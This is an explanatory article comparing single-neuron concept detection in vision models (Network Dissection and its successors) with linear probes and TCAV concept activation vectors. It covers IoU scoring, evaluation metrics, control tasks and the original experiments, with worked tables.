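# Concept activation vectors and linear probes compared with single-neuron concept detection in vision models

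## What does it mean to find a concept inside a vision model?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra", "cab" or "fire engine". Engineers build one by training a neural network, which is a long series of multiplications and additions, rather than by writing rules that turn pixels into scores. An automatic procedure adjusts the network's constants, called weights, until the scores agree with the labels on a large set of example photographs. ImageNet, the best-known of these sets, holds 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The trained network may be very accurate, but its weights are numbers with no labels to explain what they represent.

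Interpretability researchers try to work out what a vision model has learned, often by looking inside it for concepts, meaning properties that people can name, such as stripes, wheels or the colour red. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) matched concepts with individual components of a network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) matched each concept with a weighted combination of many components.

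### Layers, units and activation maps

A network computes in stages called layers. The first layer takes the pixels as input, each later layer takes the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces the class scores. A unit is one output variable of a layer. In this literature, "neuron", "channel" and "filter" usually mean the same thing as "unit".

Both 2017 papers examined convolutional networks, in which a unit applies a small grid of weights at every position across the picture. At each position, the program multiplies the weights by the values underneath them, adds up the products and, in most designs, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation at that position, and the full grid of results is its activation map. If a unit responds to vertical edges, its map has high values along a door frame and values near zero over a blank wall. Many of these experiments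 use AlexNet, an early convolutional network with 256 units in its fifth convolutional layer, each with a 13 by 13 map. Units in the early layers respond mostly to colours and textures, while detectors for objects and their parts become more common in the later ones.

### Directions in activation space

If a layer has only two units, and each unit has one activation per photograph, then every photograph gives a pair of numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point on a graph, with unit 1 on the horizontal axis and unit 2 on the vertical. The plane of the graph is the layer's activation space. A layer with 256 units has an activation space with 256 axes, which nobody can draw, but the same arithmetic applies.

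A direction in this space is a list of weights, one per unit. To read an activation *a* = (a₁, a₂) along a direction *w* = (w₁, w₂), one takes the dot product:

w · a = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂

The result is large when the point lies far along the direction of *w*. Here are four invented photographs, two of them with stripes.

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading along (1, 0) | Reading along (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
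| Zebra | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Striped shirt | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Grey horse | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Plain shirt | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Neither unit alone detects stripes. Unit 1 has the same value for the zebra and the grey horse, and unit 2 has the same value for the two shirts. The direction (1, 1) separates the striped photographs from the plain ones, because both striped photographs score 4 along it and both plain ones score 3.

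The reading along (1, 0) is the same as the column for unit 1, because 1 × a₁ + 0 × a₂ is a₁. Looking at a single unit therefore means choosing a direction in which every weight but one is zero. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) describes the single unit as the simplest case and the weight vector as the general one. Researchers find the weights in different ways. In Network Dissection, they consider only the layer's own axes and look for the unit whose map best overlaps a labelled concept. With a linear probe, they fit the weights to examples that do and do not show the concept, and Kim and colleagues call the fitted direction a concept activation vector. With dictionary learning, they use no concept labels and look for a set of directions that can together reconstruct the activations.

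Each unit is itself a direction, so the best direction always matches a concept at least as well as the best unit when both are chosen using the same measure and the same images. A better score for directions is therefore informative only on new images or on another measure, such as the effect on the model's output.

In a real layer, each unit has a map of values instead of a single value. Kim and colleagues treat every position in every map as a separate axis, which would require 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 weights for AlexNet's fifth layer. Other researchers use one weight per unit and apply the same weights at every position, so a direction has an activation map, as a unit does.

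All of this assumes that a concept corresponds to a straight line in activation space, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) describes it by splitting a model in two at some layer. An encoder maps the image to a point in activation space, a head maps that point to a class, and concepts are vectors in that space. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and consider the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found curved and other nonlinear representations.

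The layer's own axes, the neuron basis, may be special because the step that replaces negative totals with zero acts on each unit separately, so a rotated set of axes would not pass through it in the same way. But this is only a reason to look there first. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should treat the choice between neuron, direction and larger structure as a hypothesis to test, rather than assume that a model is organised at the level where their method happened to give a result.

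### Concepts and probe datasets

The word "concept" has no settled definition. Lee and colleagues quote one that covers human-interpretable features of the input that are important for the model's decisions. This definition is awkward because a feature counts as a concept only if the model relies on it, so one can no longer ask whether a model uses a given concept. The most common definition in the field is looser and covers anything that natural language can describe, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear". Barez and colleagues go further and count any reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, including units for which people have no word.

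To compare units with directions, researchers need concepts they can check against images, so they mostly use properties that people can name and label, such as a colour, texture, material, part, object or scene.

The labels are necessary because an activation of 3.2 has no meaning by itself. To name a unit or direction, a researcher runs the trained network on a probe dataset, which is a set of images labelled for the presence or absence of the concept, and checks whether the activations vary with the concept. The network's weights stay fixed, and the concept need not be one of the classes the network learned, so a researcher can look for lamps in a network trained to tell kitchens from coastlines. The kind of label depends on the method. Bau and colleagues compare where a unit's activation map is high with where the concept appears in the image, so they need pixel-level outlines for most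 concepts. Kim and colleagues need only example images of the concept and random images for contrast, and for some concepts they used only 30 pictures from a search engine.

A probe dataset also limits which concepts researchers can find. Network Dissection gives a low score to a unit that responds to something people would recognise at once but nobody labelled, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge. The number of units counted as "uninterpretable" therefore depends partly on the labels. Methods that work without labels avoid this limit at first, but someone still has to inspect the resulting directions and name them.

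### Response, reliance and readability

A researcher who reports a direction for "blue background" in a car classifier could mean that the value along this direction rises when the background is blue (response), that the score for "car" changes when that value changes (reliance), or that people who look at the images with the highest values can tell that they share blue backgrounds (readability). Papers loosely use the word "faithful" for all three. In the stricter sense, a faithful explanation matches what the model computes and relies on, regardless of how plausible it looks to a reader.

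A two-unit layer can illustrate the difference between a model responding to a concept and relying on it. Suppose the activation of unit 1, a₁, increases with the number of visible wheels, the activation of unit 2, a₂, increases with the amount of blue in the background, and the next layer computes the car score as 2a₁ + 0a₂. A probe trained on labelled photographs to predict the background colour would learn the direction (0, 1) and make no errors. Yet adding any amount along that direction would not change the car score. The colour is decodable, meaning an outside classifier can recover it from the activations, but the model does not use it.

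An accurate colour probe is weak evidence that a network has learned anything about colour. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, and fitted linear probes to the upper layers of AlexNet and of ResNet-50, a deeper network. When the weights were still random, the probes already recovered colour perfectly from ResNet-50 and from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, where guessing would have been right one time in seven. They then trained networks to classify a single property. Probes for the other two properties became less accurate but stayed above chance, although those properties were useless for the task. The same caution applies to the finding of Kim and colleagues that their colour classifiers were accurate in every layer of the networks they examined.

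The gap between what can be decoded from a network and what the network uses may be narrower for harder concepts. In a small non-visual network, Hermann and Lampinen measured how much the network used an input feature by making that feature uninformative and seeing how far accuracy fell. A simple feature remained fairly easy to decode even when it did not help predict the label, but a difficult one, which depended on a nonlinear combination of inputs, was reliably decodable only when the network was using it.

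*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) provides more direct evidence for a vision model. Huang and Chang studied a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each one. The network uses an extra class token to gather information from the patches and produce the final answer. Their network counted simple black shapes, from one to ten, with perfect accuracy. To test whether the network relied on a token, they copied it from a run on one image into a run on another and checked whether the predicted count changed. In the final layers, probes on the object tokens gave the correct count more than 90% of the time, yet copying those tokens had no effect. This is partly because the network doesn't use the object tokens after the last layer.

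In the middle layers, probes recovered the count from object tokens only poorly, but copying one token from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the model's answer from one to two, even though the token came from an object present in both. The signal was imprecise, since in a similar test with three objects, copying the token of the one shared object raised the count from one to two and never to three. Huang and Chang found the same pattern in 20 pairs of images, but they used a single network and an artificial task. The result therefore shows that such mismatches between probing and copying occur, but not how common they are.

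According to the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), early work with probes largely assumed a link between the information a probe can decode and the information the model uses. The usual test is an intervention, which changes or removes the information to see whether the output changes. Researchers can sometimes intervene on the image itself. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a car classifier whose training photographs often show a highway. The model may rely on the highway because it predicts the label, and replacing the background is one way to find out. Interventions inside the network call for more caution. Hu and colleagues note that after researchers remove one component, later components can partly compensate. When this happens, a small change in the output understates how much the removed component contributed.

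Whether people can read an explanation correctly needs its own test, because they can be confident and wrong. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed in each image. To estimate whether each network relied on the picture or the caption, they removed the captions and measured accuracy. They then showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the score, and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the model. People got the right answer from the maps 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

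The main obstacle to interpreting single units is that some are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gives the standard example of a unit in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions.

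The word "seemingly" matters in that definition because it depends on what people can name. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that a much-cited unit of this kind, which fires for foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, detects pointed objects. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires for cats' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such interpretations settle the matter, because making sense of some of what a unit does does not guarantee that the explanation is complete.

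## How does Network Dissection decide what a single unit detects?

Network Dissection scores each unit by how well it outlines one concept in an image. Bau and colleagues could apply the method to any convolutional layer of a trained network.

### From labelled pixels to a named unit

The labelled images come from Broden, the "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset", which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. It has about 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts in six categories: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, while most of the others apply to individual pixels. A program gave each pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". The average colour appears in 59,250 images, while the average scene appears in 38.

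To compare a graded activation map with an outline, which has only an inside and an outside, Bau and colleagues gave each unit *k* its own threshold, T_k, which the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all positions across the dataset. Units with weak activations get lower thresholds than units with strong ones, so every unit counts as active equally often.

The map is also much coarser than the photograph. Bau and colleagues enlarged it to the size of the label mask by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid points with weighted averages of their neighbours. They then marked every pixel where the enlarged map reached T_k. If M_k(x) is the set of marked pixels in image x, and L_c(x) is the set of pixels with the label for concept *c*, the score is the intersection over union:

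IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The sums run over all images with at least one label from the concept's category. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, Network Dissection assigns the unit the one with the highest IoU. To summarise a layer, Bau and colleagues counted the different concepts its units detect, which they called unique detectors. A layer with ten lamp units and one bed unit has two unique detectors.

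Suppose a unit fires on 500,000 pixels, a concept covers 550,000, and the two overlap on 50,000. Their union is 500,000 + 550,000 − 50,000 = 1,000,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.05, which is above the cut-off, and the unit counts as a detector. But 90% of its firing lies outside the concept, and it misses 91% of the concept's area. The overlap is still far larger than chance would produce. If the unit fires on 0.5% of a dataset of 100 million pixels, random firing would overlap the concept on only 2,750 pixels on average. The cut-off therefore identifies units whose firing is related to a concept, which is a much weaker property than the word "detector" suggests.

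The fixed firing rate also limits the score. If a concept covers a tenth of all pixels, a unit that fires on 0.5% of pixels, all within the concept, gets an IoU of only 0.005 / 0.1 = 0.05. A low score can mean that the unit fires on the wrong things, or just that the concept covers far more pixels than the unit can fire on at that rate. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the original paper, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied the threshold and found that the labels partly depended on it. With looser thresholds, more units matched colours, textures and large regions. One unit that had matched paintings and another that had matched horses both matched "brown" best. With a stricter threshold, fewer units matched objects.

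### Do people accept the labels?

Bau and colleagues had paid raters check Network Dissection's labels for units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The researchers compared these labels with short descriptions that people had written for the same units in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014). A unit counted as interpretable if raters agreed with its human description. For each interpretable unit, raters then saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and voted on whether a phrase described most of the patches. The raters did not know whether a person or Network Dissection had supplied the phrase.

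| Layer | Interpretable units | Human descriptions accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The percentages exclude units whose human description the raters had rejected, such as 62 of the 256 in conv5. The labels did worst in conv1, where Broden's colour and texture words described only a minority of units well. Texture labels were also weak in conv5, where raters accepted 39% of the algorithm's labels and 96% of the human ones. For scenes, raters accepted slightly more of the algorithm's labels (86%) than of the human ones (81%).

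### Where detectors appear

The interpretable units shift sharply from detecting colours to detecting objects as depth increases. In conv1, 36 of the 57 interpretable units detected colours and only 2 detected objects. In conv5, 12 of the 194 detected colours and 114 detected objects.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of several architectures and found the largest number of unique detectors in ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They suggest that depth helps but acknowledge that the count may favour large networks. VGG ranked first when they divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units. Tripling the width of AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 units produced many more detectors at about the same accuracy, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts.

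The training task also mattered. Networks trained to recognise places had more unique detectors than networks trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains many objects and recognising them helps to identify it. Bau and colleagues also examined networks trained without human labels, for example by solving picture puzzles or adding colour to grey photographs. These had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and the network that added colour had almost no colour detectors because its input had no colour.

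A network can lose detectors without becoming less accurate. Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training, to the scene-trained AlexNet. Accuracy went from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell sharply. They suspect the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's axes, because the number of detectors also fell when they deliberately rotated the axes.

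### Why a label can make a unit look purer than it is

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds the scores unimpressive. Bau and colleagues do not justify their IoU cut-off of 0.04, and even the best examples they show reach only about 0.3. In ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, and as many as 37 units match "airplane".

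The complaint about the best units is too harsh, because IoU is a strict measure. Two regions of equal size that share half their area have an IoU of only 0.33. The complaint about the cut-off is stronger. For regions of equal size, an IoU of 0.04 means about 8% of the unit's active area falls on the concept. Bau and colleagues reply that the cut-off changes how many detectors they count but not how the networks rank. That is a good defence of comparing networks, but it does not show whether unit 82 detects buses.

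Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested this for about fifty units with a "bus" label in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They ran the networks on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed school buses, trolleybuses or minibuses. For every unit, at least 40 of the 100 photographs that activated it most strongly belonged to other classes. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" had no buses among its top 100, although its average activation was about three times as high for buses as for other things.

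Some of this is due to the test, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so a bus in the background of a picture labelled "traffic light" counts as an error. Buses made up only 0.3% of the photographs, so the best unit's 58% is far above the base rate, but it is still lower than a reader would expect from the label "bus detector".

Looking at a unit's top images can mislead in the opposite way. Gale and colleagues describe an AlexNet unit in a later, fully connected layer for which 59 of the 60 most activating photographs show monarch butterflies. The dataset had 1,241 correctly classified monarchs, so those 59 are only 5% of them, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all. Lowering the threshold includes far more monarchs, but then over 99% of the photographs above it show something else. That percentage is so high largely because monarchs are rare, and even a small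 error rate on 720,000 other photographs produces many errors. Someone who looked only at the top 60 images would see neither problem.

Labeling units from a fixed list of concepts can also hide that a unit responds to more than one kind of thing. Bau and colleagues show a GoogLeNet unit that fires on both horses and dogs, and another that fires on both white ellipsoids and jets. Since each unit gets only its top label, a reader would see just one animal or object for each.

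Most of the caveats from Zhou, Bau and colleagues concern the opposite error, in which a good unit gets a poor score. Broden may have no label for what the unit detects, such as the corner of a room. The unit may also detect something narrower than any Broden concept, such as the leg of a wooden stool, and so overlap little with "chair". The enlarged map may be a few pixels off. The method also cannot identify a group of units that represent a concept together.

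### Later ways to label a unit

Some of these problems come from allowing only one word per unit. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the thresholds and the IoU but allowed formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used a beam search that started with single concepts and, at each step, extended the ten best formulas by one concept. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. A unit that Network Dissection labelled "bullring" turned out to respond to sports fields in general, and its IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.17.

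Longer formulas give the search more ways to fit, so a higher IoU is unsurprising here. Mu and Andreas therefore inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and 31% were polysemantic. They could not sort the units by the wording of the formulas alone. For example, one unit detects vertical rails, but Broden has no label for these, so the unit's formula, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", looks like a random mixture.

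Later papers have changed parts of this procedure. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, label several ranges of a unit's activation instead of only the highest. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula, which beam search can miss. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) removes the need for a fixed list of human-outlined concepts.

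MILAN (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022, *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*) writes a free-form description of each unit instead. For each of 20,000 units, the researchers showed people the 15 images that activated it most strongly, with the active regions marked, and collected three descriptions. They trained a captioning model on these and had it choose descriptions that were likely for the given unit but not for units in general, which discourages vague phrases. On networks left out of the training, MILAN's descriptions were closer to human ones than Network Dissection's labels were, although this comparison puts one-word labels at a disadvantage. For an ImageNet-trained AlexNet, the text-similarity scores were 0.38 and 0.24. MILAN also depends on the most strongly activating images, and it can miss part of what a unit detects. For a unit that detects both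 dog faces and cupcakes, its description left out the cupcakes.

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, needed no labelled concepts. They used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to score every probe image against each of 20,000 common English words. They then averaged the unit's activation map to get one number per image, and chose the word whose scores best matched the unit's activations. They tested the method on a network's output units, where the correct label is the class name. With the same list of concepts, CLIP-Dissect labelled 58% of these units correctly and Network Dissection 44%. The averaging discards where in the image the unit fires, which Network Dissection relies on.

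### Which scores can one trust?

Each of these methods was evaluated in its own way, by raters' votes, similarity to human descriptions, or accuracy on output units. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put such evaluations into one framework. For each input, which can be an image or a pixel, they record the unit's activation and whether the concept is present. Most published evaluations are formulas for comparing the two resulting lists of numbers, and they collected 18 such formulas.

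In the motivating example, a unit that fires for pets is tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It fires on the dogs and the cat.

| Description | Share of firing inputs that show the concept | Share of concept inputs that make the unit fire | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

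The first measure is the same for "pet" and "animal", even though "animal" is too general. "Dog" and "cat" get perfect scores on the second, even though they are too specific. Only IoU is highest for "pet" alone. Oikarinen and colleagues call the first measure recall and the second precision, but others, including Gale and colleagues, use "precision" for the first.

The two sanity checks turn this example into a general test. In the Missing Labels Test, Oikarinen and colleagues start with a good description of a unit and delete each of its positive labels with a probability of one half, which imitates a description that is too specific. In the Extra Labels Test, they add positive labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, which imitates one that is too general. A metric should give the damaged labels a lower score. To pass, it had to do so for more than 90% of units by at least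 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran the checks on simulated units that match their concept perfectly and on real units in eight settings, covering both vision and language models. These are some of the results for real units, as the share of units whose score fell:

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firing inputs that show the concept | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
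| Share of concept inputs that make the unit fire | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fails |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |

Only IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve and the F1 score passed. The F1 score always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses, among other measures, the difference in mean activation, which compares a unit's average activation on inputs with and without the concept.

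Most failures happen because concepts are rare. Suppose a concept appears in one input out of 1,000 and a unit detects it perfectly. Deleting half of the concept's labels creates a mismatch on one input in 2,000, so accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995, which is too small a drop to pass the test. IoU ignores inputs where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent, so it falls from 1 to 0.5 however rare the concept is.

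This supports Network Dissection's IoU formula, but not its cut-off. For the earlier unit with an IoU of 0.05, deleting half of the concept's labels lowers the score to about 0.033, and doubling them at random lowers it to about 0.034. The score drops both times, as it should, even though 90% of the unit's firing is outside the concept. Such a check can show that IoU ranks a better description above a worse one, but not that the best available description is good. Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing as necessary but not sufficient.

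The results weaken the human check more. The raters saw only patches where the unit fired, so their votes roughly measure the share of firing inputs that show the concept. That share never fell in the Extra Labels Test. A rater who sees fifteen patches of dogs has no reason to reject the label "animal", so the 71% for conv5 is poor evidence that the labels are specific enough.

IoU also has a weakness that the checks do not detect. Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well each metric separates correct from incorrect descriptions, using units whose correct description is known, mostly output units. Correlation scored 0.877 on average and IoU scored 0.814, where 1 is perfect. They attribute the gap to the threshold, which treats barely active and strongly active positions alike. This is a modest reason to prefer correlation, since hidden units may behave differently.

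The framework covers directions as well as units. Oikarinen and colleagues included linear probes in their tests, and they criticise work on TCAV for not evaluating whether its concept directions are good. Accuracy, a common score for a probe, is adequate when about half of the examples show the concept, but it can be high despite a poor match when the concept is rare.

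## How do linear probes and TCAV find and test a concept direction?

Network Dissection tests only individual units, which are the axes of a layer's activation space, so it can miss a concept that several units represent together. Researchers usually use linear probes to search in other directions. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced these probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to compare the layers of image networks.

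### What a linear probe measures

To train a probe for stripes, a researcher runs labelled images through a finished network and records the activations *a* at one layer. The probe then computes

p = σ(w · a + b)

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability that the image shows stripes. An optimiser adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The network's own weights stay frozen. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without changing what they measure.

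Alain and Bengio trained probes to predict the same classes as the network itself. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the probe after the first block of layers misclassified 94% of validation images, and the probe after the last block misclassified 31%. The error fell at almost every block in between. The later layers cannot contain more information about the image, because they compute everything from the earlier ones, but the information is in a form that is easier for a linear probe to use. Alain and Bengio compare this to a photograph of a lion and a printout of the same file as raw code. The code has at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only from the photograph.

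A probe's accuracy therefore shows that a weighted sum of the layer's activations is enough to recover the property, but not that training put the property there. On handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of an untrained network, because even random layers can make the digits easier to separate. Accuracy also does not show that the network uses the property, as the car classifier with the blue backgrounds illustrated. Low accuracy shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at that point in the network, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out.

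### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

A probe can also succeed by memorising its training images. AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer gives 43,264 numbers per image, and a linear classifier with more weights than training images can almost always separate two sets of those images perfectly, even if the sets are random. So only accuracy on new images is informative, and memorising can still help there if the new images closely resemble the training images.

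Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect in language. Their probes predicted a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also built a control task in which every distinct word got one of 45 tags at random and kept it wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always be an adverb. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

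| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate, but the small neural network could have done almost as well on arbitrary labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although the linear probe also memorised a lot. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%, against 96.6% on the second) but more selective on the second (31.4, against 26.0 on the first).

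However, a high control score can come from the activations rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74% on a similar control task, which made it appear the least selective of those compared, although another test in the same paper had suggested otherwise. The control tag depends only on the word, so the task is easy whenever the word is easy to identify from the activations.

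For images, researchers usually just shuffle the labels. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that probes trained on shuffled labels for 1,000 classes scored 0.02% to 0.20% on correctly labelled test images, compared with 0.1% for guessing. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) also found that control probes for object class, number and spatial arrangement performed poorly.

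Shuffling the labels is a weaker check than the one for words. If the shuffled labels follow no pattern that carries over to new images, even a probe that has memorised every training image will do no better than guessing on the test images. That result can rule out some mistakes, such as test images leaking into the training set, but it does not measure how much the probe can memorise. A closer equivalent to the check for words would give random labels to things that recur across images, for example by labelling every beagle "striped" and every poodle "plain".

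### From a probe to a concept activation vector

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) starts with a probe, then measures how sensitive the model's output is to the concept. According to *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026), the probe's accuracy indicates whether the layer encodes the concept, and the output's sensitivity indicates whether the model uses it.

To test whether stripes matter to a network's zebra score, a researcher collects striped pictures and random ones, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at a chosen layer. The classifier's boundary is the set of activations a where w · a + b = 0, which is a line if the layer has two units and a hyperplane if it has more. The weight vector w is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side. Dividing w by its length gives the concept activation vector (CAV), *v*.

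The separation is rarely clean. According to Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, these classifiers are typically 80% to 95% accurate.

The next step uses the rest of the network. Let h(a) be the zebra score that the later layers compute from the activations *a*. The conceptual sensitivity of an image is the rate at which this score changes as its activations move along the CAV:

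S = lim (ε → 0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the score rises with each unit's activation. Its dot product with *v* combines these rates into one number, the directional derivative S. If S is positive, moving the activations slightly towards stripes raises the zebra score for that image. The researcher can compute S without editing the image or retraining the network.

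The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive:

TCAV score = (number of zebra images with S > 0) / (number of zebra images)

Here is an invented layer with two units, a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) and five zebra pictures.

| Picture | Gradient | Sensitivity along the CAV (0.6, 0.8) | Sensitivity along unit 1 (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0 |
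| C | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | −1 |
| D | (1, −1) | −0.2 | 1 |
| E | (2, −1) | 0.4 | 2 |
| Share positive | | 4 of 5 = 0.8 | 3 of 5 = 0.6 |

For picture C, the sensitivity along the CAV is −1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.2. Four of the five values in that column are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8.

The last column shows the same test for unit 1 alone. The unit's sensitivity is the first entry of the gradient, and its score is 0.6. TCAV can therefore test units as well as learned directions. The 0.6 describes how the unit affects the zebra score, and it relates to stripes only if another method, such as Network Dissection, has linked the unit to them.

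### Repeated training and relative CAVs

Any set of pictures produces a CAV, including a random one. To screen out meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues train the classifier many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, and get a TCAV score for the concept each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the expected value if the direction raised the class score for half of the images and lowered it for the other half. The test is two-sided because an average far below 0.5 would show that the concept tends to lower the class score. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are several tests.

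Others instead compare the scores with those of random directions, as Nicolson and colleagues describe. Testing a single unit would require some comparison of this kind, because the unit is not trained against random pictures and has only one score.

CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often point in similar directions and so get similar scores. To tell such concepts apart, Kim and colleagues train a relative CAV, which contrasts a concept with related ones instead of random pictures, for example striped pictures with dotted and meshed ones. A high TCAV score then means that moving away from dots and mesh towards stripes raises the zebra score. The result depends on the alternatives, so "striped" can score high just because the researcher chose poor ones.

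### What did the original experiments show?

Kim and colleagues first checked whether their CAVs matched the intended concepts, sorting new pictures by how closely their activations lined up with a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes with a CAV trained on photographs of chief executives, the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because of the executives' suits and ties.

They then applied TCAV to two ImageNet classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception v3. They found that red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. The "female" concept was highly relevant to aprons, although gender was not among the labels. Arms mattered more for dumbbells than the other concepts did, which fits an earlier finding that images generated to look like dumbbells to a network often included an arm. For zebras, dots had a high score in one layer of GoogLeNet, but that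 CAV failed the significance test. Among all the CAVs that passed, stripes were the most important texture.

These results are plausible, but nobody knows what the two networks rely on. A method that reproduced people's expectations would also have linked zebras to stripes. The apron result is a little more persuasive because it's less obvious, though it also fits a stereotype.

On held-out pictures, the classifiers for colour were accurate at every layer, while those for people and objects became more accurate in the later layers. Kim and colleagues use the accuracy at each layer as a rough guide to where a network learns a concept. This does not work for colour, because a classifier can decode it even from an untrained network.

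The experiment with captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers is the best evidence because the networks' accuracy without captions provides an approximate correct answer to check TCAV against. Kim and colleagues trained four networks, varying how often a random word replaced the correct caption. For each class, they made one CAV from the pictures and another from the captions with the remaining pixels shuffled.

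For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the picture's TCAV scores were correspondingly higher. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable, and the picture's TCAV score rose too.

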